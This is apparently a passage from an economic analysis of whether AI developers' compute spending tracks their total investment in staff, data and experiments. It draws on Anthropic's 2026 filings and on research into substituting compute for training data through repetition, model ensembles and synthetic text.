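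If chip prices followed a steady trend, a forecaster could convert between dollars and computation, but prices sometimes move against the trend. In September 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 cost $3.28 an hour, about 22% more than a month earlier, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean site iNews24. A company that rented the same chips at the new rate would have appeared to increase its investment in compute by about 22% without doing any more computation.

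Even FLOP may be the wrong unit for research. If a new method has to be tested on a model close in size to the best ones, the relevant unit is a whole experiment, which takes more FLOP as the best models grow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates σ for the same companies using both units. Relative to wages, the price of a FLOP fell sharply, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. For example, if each year the largest training runs use four times as many FLOP and a dollar buys 49% more FLOP, an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size becomes about 2.7 times as expensive every year. If compute's share of the budget is rising, the CES rule implies that σ is above 1 when compute is measured in FLOP and below 1 when it is measured in experiments. The paper's estimates fall on both sides of 1.

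### How compute absorbs the inputs it hides

A forecaster can also do without cost shares. The usual method is to plot past capability against past compute, fit a line and extend it. This can work even when compute is only part of the cause. Suppose the true relationship, leaving out data, is:

log Y = a × log C + b × log L

Suppose also that log L grows k times as fast as log C. Then log L equals k × log C plus a constant, and substituting this in gives:

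log Y = (a + bk) × log C + constant

A forecaster who fits a line to compute alone gets a slope of a + bk, where bk is the contribution of staff. This term is useful in a proxy because it includes the work of staff the forecaster never counted, although statisticians call it omitted-variable bias and usually try to remove it.

For example, let a and b both be 0.5, and suppose compute spending triples every year while staff grows 1.6-fold, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI. Assume for now that chip prices are constant, so dollars and FLOP grow at the same rate. Then k is log 1.6 divided by log 3, or about 0.43, and the fitted slope is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.71. The fit exactly reproduces output's 2.19-fold annual growth, even though the true effect of compute is only 0.5.

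The next table applies the same fit to four possible futures. All figures except k are growth factors per year.

| Future | Compute | Staff | k | True output | Output predicted from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | 3.00 | 1.60 | 0.43 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Both slow down in proportion | 1.73 | 1.26 | 0.43 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Hiring stops | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| Only compute slows down | 1.73 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

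The fit forecasts well only while k stays constant. In a slowdown, it remains accurate if compute and staff slow down together. If only hiring stops, it overstates output, by a factor of about 3.2 after five years. If only compute slows, it is too pessimistic because it includes a slowdown in hiring that hasn't happened.

The forecaster can't detect this from past data. If compute and staff have always grown in the same proportion, a = 0.71 and b = 0 fit the data as well as a = 0.29 and b = 1. If compute were frozen, progress would stop in the first case, but in the second, output would still grow 1.6-fold a year as long as hiring continued. Telling the two cases apart requires an experiment or a period in which that proportion changed.

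For example, when Whitfill and colleagues include staff as well as compute in their model, their parameter values imply weights of about 0.60 for the compute used in research and training and 0.29 for staff, with METR's time horizon as the output. Their compute-only equation has a slope of 0.89, the sum of the two weights, which equals a + bk when k is 1. Adding staff changed their forecast very little. Staff has about a third of the total weight but accounts for only about a tenth of growth, because OpenAI's headcount has grown much more slowly than its FLOP.

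The value of k is not well established. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experiment compute both roughly triple each year. That would make k about 1 and raise the slope in the invented example from 0.71 to 1. Deciding which figure is closer to the truth requires budget records.

A constant k is a weaker requirement than constant cost shares. If compute spending triples each year while staff grows 1.6-fold, payroll keeps its share of the budget only if average pay rises 88% a year. If pay rises more slowly, compute takes up a growing share and total spending is no longer a fixed multiple of compute spending. But the fit on compute still works as long as a, b and k stay the same.

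But a changing budget is a reason to doubt that a and b stay the same. With flat wages and chips that improve by 49% a year, a cost-minimizing developer would shift its spending this quickly only if σ were about 2.6. Under CES, the weights equal the cost shares, so they change along with the budget. If compute's share rises from 50% to 91% and k stays at 0.43, the slope rises from 0.71 to 0.95, and the line on the graph bends upward even though the relationship between compute and staff has not changed.

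The choice between FLOP and dollars also affects whether the proxy includes improvements in chips. Suppose that chips improve by 49% a year in the same example, so that FLOP grow 4.47-fold while dollars triple, and output grows 2.67-fold. A fit on FLOP has a slope of 0.66, while a fit on dollars has a slope of 0.90 because it also includes the effect of better chips. Both fit the past perfectly. If chips then stop improving while spending and hiring continue as before, output grows 2.19-fold a year. The FLOP fit predicts 2.06-fold growth, and the dollar fit still predicts 2.67-fold. A forecaster who expects chip prices to level off, as Cotra did, should therefore not extend a trend fitted to dollars.

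### The Lucas critique

In all these examples, k results from decisions. Developers choose how many people to hire for each dollar of chips, and they choose differently when circumstances change. Robert Lucas made this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) about the models that governments then used to plan economic policy, which were equations fitted to the past behavior of households and companies. He argued that people adapt their behavior to the conditions they expect, so a new policy changes the equations themselves. A model can therefore forecast well for years and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy.

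His best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and output. Each supplier in his model sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, suppliers partly mistake this for higher demand for their own products and produce more, so output rises with inflation in the historical data. But this relationship depends on nobody trying to use it. If the government raises inflation permanently to increase output, suppliers come to expect the inflation and output returns to its previous path.

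Restrictions on chip exports raise the same problem for AI forecasts. Suppose a restriction makes compute ten times more expensive relative to labor for the companies it affects. Their compute spending relative to payroll would, by the CES rule, rise to 3.2 times its old level if σ is 0.5 and fall to a tenth if σ is 2. A slope fitted before the restriction is based on the old k, so it applies to neither case. Companies' responses would also depend on how long they expect the restriction to last. A company that expects it to end within a year might keep its staff and wait, while one that expects it to last might reorganize its research around methods that need fewer chips.

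Lucas considered his critique only occasionally important for short-term forecasts, and he noticed that successful forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors instead of trusting a fixed set of numbers. The AI Futures Project's frequent revisions have a similar effect. But Lucas warned that over longer periods, ignoring why a relationship drifts leads to large and unpredictable errors. Cotra's median date was 30 years away when she published it, long enough for developers to change how they divide their budgets.

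His remedy was to model how people's decisions depend on the policy, which he thought was possible when the policy is a clear rule they understand. For AI, a forecaster would replace the fixed k with an estimate of how developers change their hiring and data budgets when compute becomes cheaper, more expensive or harder to get. The estimate requires records of spending and prices, ideally from periods when prices moved sharply.

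## Whether spending on compute tracks spending on staff, data and experiments

Few AI developers published records of this kind before 2026, because most leading developers were private companies or divisions of much larger companies. MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs in January 2026. In October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public and published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A week later it added its third-quarter accounts in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

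These records can test two versions of premise 2. The weak version is that budgets for compute, staff, data and experiments all rise in the same years. The strong version is that they rise in proportion. A forecaster needs the strong version to calculate total spending by multiplying compute spending by a fixed number.

### What it cost to build a model before 2024

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated the cost of developing four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The estimate covered depreciation of the chips used for experiments and the final training run, electricity, and researchers' pay, including stock. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Developers therefore spent between about $1 and $2.50 on compute, counting both hardware and energy, for every dollar they spent on research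 staff.

Staff was a large cost even for models known for using many chips. Its share of the cost varied widely, though, and four models are too few to reveal a trend. Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of chips and energy for the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They had no comparable series for pay, so their work doesn't show whether the cost shares were stable over time.

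### Compute's share of Anthropic's costs

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, a 3.8-fold increase, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone.

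Total operating costs equal revenue minus operating profit, or revenue plus operating loss. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.163 billion and an operating loss of about $2.1 billion, so its operating costs were about $3.3 billion. The last column of the table excludes stock paid to employees and charitable donations, which were both large in 2026 but did not cost the company cash.

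| Period | Compute and infrastructure | All operating costs | Compute's share | Share without stock pay and donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | $3.3 billion | 72% | 77% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 53% | 61% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.5 billion | 56% | 68% |

Compute's share of total spending was not constant. Total costs grew 5.2-fold between the first two periods, so using compute spending as a proxy for total spending would have understated the growth by about a quarter, or about a fifth if stock pay and donations are excluded. These errors are modest beside a fourfold rise, but they arose in a single year.

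The totals also include the costs of running a large business, which have little to do with research. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the same two half-years, and selling that much more requires salespeople, support staff and lawyers. A falling compute share is therefore weak evidence that the company changed how it does research.

Anthropic's accounts suit this test better than those of most developers because the company mostly rents its chips. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports capital spending of only $482 million in the first half of 2026, so the compute expense is close to the cost of the compute the company used in that period. A company that buys its chips records the purchase as an investment and spreads the cost over later years, so its annual expense lags behind its spending on chips. Anthropic has begun to buy some chips, which will make its later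 accounts less suitable for this test.

Anthropic's compute expense rose by about 78% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but part of that increase may reflect higher prices. Short-term capacity accounted for $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total and, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under long contracts. Anthropic did not publish the premium. If it was 50%, and if the company bought nothing at such prices in the second quarter, the quantity of compute rose by only 48%. Part of the recovery in compute's share would then reflect higher prices rather than more computation per employee.

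### The compute that serves users

Epoch AI broke down the 2025 costs of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and listing documents for the two Chinese companies. Anthropic's compute expense includes compute used to serve customers, which a measure of investment in AI progress should leave out.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
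| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for users | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | Included below | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

Anthropic used 40% of its compute to serve users, MiniMax 21% and Z.ai 5%. Comparing total compute spending would therefore overstate Anthropic's research effort relative to Z.ai's by more than half.

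The press had reported that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so Epoch AI estimated that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Figures that Anthropic later published imply a compute expense of about $7.4 billion for 2025, fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for the two kinds of compute together.

The same method fails for 2026. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The 48 cents covers research as well as serving customers, so serving customers can no longer cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. That cost must have fallen a lot, but the accounts don't show by how much.

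The comparison then depends on the share of compute used to serve users, which outsiders have to guess. The next table tries three values of that share for the third quarter of 2026, starting with the share from 2025. For staff, it uses the $1.7 billion in employee compensation reported by Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*.

| Users' share of compute | Research compute in the quarter | Multiple of the average quarter in 2025 | Staff as a share of staff plus research compute |
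|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $5.9 billion | 5.8 | 22% |
| 60% | $3.9 billion | 3.8 | 30% |
| 80% | $2.0 billion | 1.9 | 46% |

Anthropic's research compute may have doubled or grown sixfold in a little over a year. That is too much uncertainty to track research using total compute spending.

The last column gives the defense more support. Anthropic spent $5.80 on compute for every dollar of pay, compared with the $1 to $2.50 that Cottier and colleagues found, but its figure includes compute for users and theirs does not. If users took between about 58% and 82% of Anthropic's compute, the staff share of research costs was within the earlier range of 29–49%. On the same basis, the share was 28% at Z.ai and 25% at MiniMax, just below that range. The division of money between researchers and the chips they use may therefore have changed much less than it appears from the headline figures.

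A weakness of this comparison is that company-wide payrolls include people who do no research, while Cottier and colleagues counted only researchers. Excluding them would lower all three recent shares, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

### Headcount and pay

Spending on staff can rise because a company hires more people or pays them more. Headcount records cover a longer period than pay records, and they show staff growing more slowly than compute at both developers with usable figures.

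Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's introduction to its data on chip users, OpenAI's budget was about $16 billion in 2025, and the company committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

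Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates annual growth of 1.7-fold for OpenAI and threefold for Anthropic from Epoch AI's staff counts, which come from press reports. Its own estimates, which also use counts from market research firms, are twofold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind. The research firms often report higher headcounts and do not publish their methods. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers for his company.

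Anthropic's new accounts help to decide between the estimates. Kabir gives the average cost of an employee as $106,920 a month, and dividing the total staff cost by this implies a staff of about 5,300. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that the company grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023. Growing from 300 to 5,300 means growing about 2.9-fold a year, which favors the estimate based on press reports.

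Compute spending per employee has therefore risen. In 2023 Anthropic spent about $2.2 million on compute per employee, based on its average headcount that year. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent at an annual rate of about $7.4 million per employee. Because chips also improved, the FLOP available per employee rose even more.

Rising pay per employee could have closed the gap in dollars. An Anthropic employee now costs the company about $1.3 million a year. For the ratio of compute spending to payroll to have stayed the same since 2023, the average employee would have had to cost about $390,000 then, which is plausible for a young AI company. The strong version of premise 2 might therefore hold for Anthropic's spending, even though it fails for its headcount.

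Most of that pay is probably stock. Excluding $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, the gap between Anthropic's operating result and its adjusted result implies about $1.1 billion in stock-based pay for the quarter. The value of stock pay depends on how investors value the company. According to Sacra, Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. A rise like that can make labor look like a much larger investment even if the number of researchers stays the same, so payroll is also a flawed measure of effort.

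#### Meta's offers in 2025

The best-known jump in spending on talent came from Meta, which offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 to catch up with the leading developers. Kabir writes that one package, reportedly worth more than $1 billion, went to a researcher who left after a year. Critics of the compute proxy could cite the episode as a counterexample, because the market rate for a few hundred people jumped within months while chip prices did not.

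Meta's offers to researchers are a counterexample to any claim that the prices of staff and compute move together, but a much weaker one to the claim that budgets do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the offers came with a promise that the new group would have "industry-leading levels of compute", and that Meta signed large contracts to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave beginning in late 2025. The researchers wanted the chips, and Meta had little reason to buy one without the other. The jumps in spending on researchers and chips would look separate in quarterly records but like a single jump in annual ones.

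The sums were also small relative to Meta's hardware. At the September 2026 rental price of $3.28 an hour, $1 billion would rent about 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year. Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025. A forecaster who tracked only Meta's compute would have accounted for nearly all of its spending, but might well have missed the reason its models were about to change.

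#### When compute does the work of staff

Spending on compute is also becoming harder to separate from spending on staff. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software on their own, do work that OpenAI would once have hired programmers to do, but the company records their cost as compute. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

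If AI systems do some of the labor, headcount understates how much labor has grown, and compute captures the part that headcount leaves out. This makes compute a better proxy for total effort. But it also makes past ratios of compute to staff a poor guide, because they date from a time when humans did all of the labor.

### Experiments and the choice of a compute figure

A forecaster who tracks compute can choose to measure the largest training run, a developer's research compute or the world's stock of AI chips. The choice hardly mattered until about 2023 because all three grew fast, but they have since diverged.

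Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. But experiments now cost more than final training runs. Josh You (2025) estimated in Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and $2 billion to serving users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, including basic research.

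Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had found that extra training in reasoning improved a model more per dollar than making the initial model larger, and it could apply that training sooner to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary because training in reasoning would soon need a great deal of compute too.

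In the same year, OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the company's investment by its latest training run would have concluded that it was cutting back. Grok 4 has the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its developer, xAI, had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, less than half of OpenAI's 1.7 million. Ranking the two companies by their largest known runs would put them in the wrong order, though this may be partly because xAI's rivals keep their figures secret.

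The stock of AI chips, by contrast, includes too much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The other chips are used to recommend videos, serve smaller companies' models and do work in biology and robotics. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total and used about half of its capacity for its cloud business.

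A constant share would do no harm, but the share is rising.

| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models (FLOP) | About fivefold a year since 2020 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity (H100 equivalents) | About fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| OpenAI's data center capacity (electrical power) | About threefold a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| World stock of AI chips (H100 equivalents) | About threefold in 2025 |

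If a developer quadruples its computing capacity every year while the world's capacity triples, after two years the developer has 16 times as much and the world 9 times as much. The world's stock would understate the developer's growth by 44%. Epoch AI points out that this difference in growth rates cannot last. At that pace, two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute would have 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production does. The world's stock of chips is therefore a loose proxy for the leading developers' compute today, and would become a close one if they came to use most of it.

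Research compute fits the defense best, because it includes the compute used for experiments but not the compute used to serve customers. It also would not have fallen when OpenAI moved from one large training run to many smaller ones. But developers seldom publish it. Most of the available figures are OpenAI's for 2024, Anthropic's for 2025, and those in the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, and only the Chinese figures come from the companies' own financial statements. The size of the largest run is still the right figure for deciding whether anyone has enough compute to train a model that needs, say, 10³⁰ FLOP.

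This result somewhat weakens premise 1, because the kind of compute that tracks total investment most closely is one of the hardest to measure.

### Spending on data

Developers buy two main kinds of data. One is text and answers written by people, often experts who solve problems in law, medicine or programming. The other is training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software projects where a model can practice a task and receive a score. The accounts above don't list either kind separately.

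TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (Zeff, 2025) cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Surge, which sells human-made data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, reportedly had revenue of $1.2 billion across all its customers in 2024. OpenAI alone spent almost six times that amount on compute that year.

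If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments in the twelve months to September 2026, that was about 5% of the roughly $22 billion it spent on compute. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had operating costs of $17.5 billion. About $4 billion of that, or 23%, went on things other than compute, employees' pay and the donation charges. Data purchases were therefore at most 23% of operating costs, and presumably much less, since the $4 billion also covered marketing, offices, legal costs and other expenses. The same calculation gives a maximum of 27% for MiniMax and 15% for Z.ai, which presumably also spent much less than that on data.

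These figures are levels, but testing premise 2 requires growth rates. The market for training environments barely existed before 2025, so spending on them must have risen very fast, probably faster than spending on compute for a year or two. It therefore can't have stayed in constant proportion to spending on compute. Spending on data rose in the same years as spending on compute, which supports only the weak version of the premise.

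Some spending on data is also recorded under other categories. The cost of an environment that employees build themselves appears in payroll. Compute budgets include the cost of generating training data with a model, and a forecaster outside the company cannot separate that cost from the rest.

This gap in the records hardly affects forecasts of total spending. If data made up 5% of a developer's costs and data spending then quadrupled while nothing else changed, total spending would rise by 15%, less than Anthropic's compute bill grows in two months. Whether the right kind of data is running out is a separate question.

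### What researchers said was holding them back

Budgets show what companies buy, which may differ from what they need most. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and industry about this and published the results in 2023.

More of the researchers CSET surveyed named talent than compute as an important factor in the success of their projects. More would also spend additional funding on talent than on compute, and more said that a lack of talent, rather than compute, limited which projects they took on. They cited the availability of data more often than compute as a reason for rejecting a project. CSET concluded that governments could not treat compute as "an all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress.

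The survey is good evidence that compute isn't the only scarce input. It is weaker evidence against using compute as a proxy for total investment, for three reasons related to who answered and when.

CSET's respondents represented the field as a whole, while the proxy concerns a handful of companies at its frontier. Academics and industry researchers reported similar use of hardware, which could not have happened if many of the industry respondents had been training the largest models. Respondents who used the most compute were more worried about getting enough of it and more often made it their top priority for extra money, and the companies in the spending records are among the heaviest users.

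The survey also predates most of the spending in question. Anthropic spent less on compute in all of 2023 than in an average week of the third quarter of 2026. The researchers answered when compute was a modest expense for most people in the field.

A shortage of talent does not stop spending on staff and compute from rising together. Researchers who would rather have another colleague than more chips are not dividing their money most efficiently, perhaps because a university cannot pay what a good engineer earns elsewhere. A company with enough money can outbid its rivals by offering higher pay, as Meta has tried to do. Its payroll then rises along with its compute budget even though the number of good researchers does not, so compute can track total spending well and still overstate how much extra research the spending buys.

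### Rising together, but not in step

The records support the weak version of premise 2. Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) that AI companies keep improving their technology by scaling up both compute and labor, and every series with figures for more than one year shows the same pattern. Compute, headcount and total costs have all grown quickly at the leading developers.

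The strong version of the claim fails in most of its testable forms. Headcount has grown more slowly than compute, and Anthropic's total costs have grown faster than its compute bill. Only the ratio of research compute to payroll may have stayed roughly constant, and that depends on how Anthropic divides its compute between researchers and customers, which is unknown.

Extending a trend in compute requires only that k, the ratio of growth in log staff to growth in log compute, stay constant. With compute measured in dollars, the growth rates above give the following values of k.

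| Developer | Staff growth per year | Growth of compute spending per year | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 to 2.0 | 3 | 0.43 to 0.63 |
| Anthropic | 2.4 to 3.0 | 4 | 0.63 to 0.79 |

The ranges overlap only at 0.63, so the two companies could have the same k only if the high estimate of OpenAI's staff and the low estimate of Anthropic's are both right. The accounts support the high estimate for Anthropic. More likely, the two companies have divided their growth differently, and Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that staff triples every year describes Anthropic better than OpenAI.

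The difference is large enough to affect a forecast. In the earlier example, where compute and staff each have an exponent of 0.5, a forecaster who ignores changes in chip prices and fits a line to OpenAI's history, with a k of 0.43, gets a slope of 0.71. For a company whose compute spending grows fourfold a year, the forecaster would then predict that output grows about 2.7-fold a year. If the company also triples its staff every year, output actually grows about 3.5-fold a year. After three years the forecast would be too low by a factor of more than two.

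Plans for compute can also change faster than any trend fitted to them. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* describes internal projections in which OpenAI would spend about $235 billion on compute through 2028 and Anthropic would spend less than a third of that, with its growth slowing. By September 2026, Anthropic had contracts requiring it to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months, nearly as much as the most it had planned to spend through 2028. Its commitments totaled about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure.

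Tully counts $630 billion in agreements by Anthropic for infrastructure services and equipment, 70% of which the company cannot cancel, whatever happens to its revenue. Spending on staff is more flexible, because a company can stop hiring within weeks. All the records so far come from years when every budget was growing. In a downturn, a developer with contracts like these would have to cut people and data first, and its compute spending would keep rising after its total effort had begun to fall.

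## How far compute can buy data

Data makes up a small part of developers' budgets, but even a cheap input can slow progress if nobody can get more of it. Under premise 3, a developer that runs short of data can use its chips to make more, or to learn more from what it already has. Whether a forecast can leave out data depends on how much additional compute it takes to replace a given amount of it.

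### Barnett's argument that compute runs short first

In his 2023 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argued that developers would run short of compute before they ran short of data. He started from the cost of training a model with N parameters on D tokens, which in FLOP is about:

C = 6 × N × D

According to Chinchilla, a scaling law from 2022, a developer gets the best model for its compute by increasing N and D at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Replacing N with D/20 gives:

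D = √(20 × C / 6)

So the amount of data needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute quadruples, the data requirement only doubles. Barnett also cited an estimate that low-quality internet text could sustain dataset growth until at least 2030 and possibly until 2050. He thought that after that, developers could use compute to generate text, or train on images and video.

The square-root rule is correct, but it doesn't show which input runs short first, because that also depends on supply. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put the growth of web text at 3% a year and the growth of pre-training compute at fourfold a year. Under the square-root rule, the need for data therefore doubles every year, far faster than the supply of web text grows. If the largest training run now used a tenth of all usable text, the largest run would need all of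 it in about three and a half years.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes from this difference in growth rates that data is the true limiting factor, the opposite of Barnett's conclusion. It also treats compute as effectively unbounded, which is an exaggeration because chips cost money. But the right test is to compare data needs with data supply, and Barnett's square-root rule covers only needs.

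### How developers train models now

Developers have also moved away from the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Smaller models are cheaper to serve, so developers train smaller models on much more text than that ratio implies. Kim and colleagues mention ratios as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter.

A recent example is MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger of two language models that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Xiaomi pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model uses 42 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the ratio of training tokens to active parameters is about 700 to 1. At 20 to 1, the same compute would have trained a model with about 250 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens. This comparison is rough, because the best ratio may be different for models that use a fraction of their parameters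 at a time.

Xiaomi therefore used about six times as much data as Barnett's rule would suggest. This gives developers a reserve, because if text ran short, they could train larger models on less of it, though each token would cost about six times as much to serve. That would be one way to substitute compute for data, with the extra cost coming after training. If data needs doubled every year, a sixfold reserve would last about two and a half years.

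Xiaomi's smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, has 15 billion active parameters. In the text-only stage, Xiaomi trained it on 26 trillion tokens and the larger model on 27 trillion. At a constant ratio of tokens to active parameters, the larger model would have needed 2.8 times as many tokens as the smaller one. The amounts would be this close if Xiaomi had used nearly all the text it considered worth using, though there could be other reasons. Xiaomi then trained the smaller model on another 22 trillion tokens in a stage that added images, video and audio, the kind of data Barnett hoped would fill the gap.

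### Repeating the same text

The easiest way to use more compute without more data is to train on the same text for several epochs, or full passes. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that additional epochs help, with diminishing returns, and that adding computer code to the text let training scale up by another factor of two.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly the returns to repeating data diminish. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. For each run that repeated data, they worked out how much fresh text would have given a model of the same size the same loss (its error in predicting unseen text). A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five epochs with up to 20 tokens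 per parameter, and after about ten epochs with 300.

These figures imply that, if each repeat is worth half a fresh pass, the four repeats in a five-epoch run count as two fresh passes. The run is then equivalent to one pass over a corpus three times as large. Ten epochs are equivalent to one pass over a corpus 5.5 times as large.

Beyond some point, spending more compute on the same data raised the loss. With 500 million tokens of unique text, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. A larger model or more epochs would raise the loss, because the model starts to memorize its training text. Larger models reach this point after fewer epochs. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

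Kim and colleagues got past this limit in 2025 by changing the training method. They used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They first strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorization by pulling parameters toward zero. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one, and with this tuning, performance kept improving as models grew. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised the estimate to 5.17 times. The standard method already repeated its text, so these gains come on top of those from repetition.

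This result took a lot of compute. Each of the five models was 140 times as large as Chinchilla's rule gives for 200 million tokens. Training all five for at least eight epochs took at least 5,600 times as much compute as training one model of the recommended size for one epoch. If text were unlimited, a developer with 5,600 times as much compute would use about 75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues got the equivalent of 3.75 times as much data, compared with a baseline that already used more compute than Chinchilla's rule gives. Compute can clearly replace text, but at these rates it is a poor substitute.

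Compute appeared to replace more data when researchers continued training an existing model on mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens. The starting model had already learned from a large general corpus, which may be why it needed so little specialized text.

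All of these gains required a better method as well as more compute to make up for the missing data. Before the researchers changed the weight decay, using more compute on the same text eventually made the models worse. This part of premise 3 therefore depends on developers continuing to find such methods.

### Text that models write

A developer can also have a model write new training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes textbook-style text, which a model composes, from web rephrasing. In rephrasing, the model rewrites a web page, for example as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. The facts still come from the page, but the training text presents them in several forms.

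Kim, Kotha and colleagues followed up their work on infinite compute with *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). They rewrote 164,000 web documents, again about 200 million tokens, up to 32 times each. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the originals and the rewrites did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. More than 32 versions would probably not have helped much. The 32 versions came to about 3.7 billion tokens and substituted for about 96 million additional real tokens, or nearly 40 synthetic tokens for each real one.

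Expanding each document worked better than rewriting it. The generator inserted explanations of how each part of the document led to the next, and the gain rose to 1.80 times. These explanations were shorter than the rephrased documents, so the exchange rate fell to about 14 synthetic tokens for one real token.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) adapted the rewriting to the model as it trained. They started with a tenth of the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, an amount they consider realistic for future leading models. Whenever the model stopped improving, they retrained the generator to write text that was good, faithful to its source and useful to the model at that stage. This was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as repetition alone. At 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, their models beat models trained on the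 full amount of real text.

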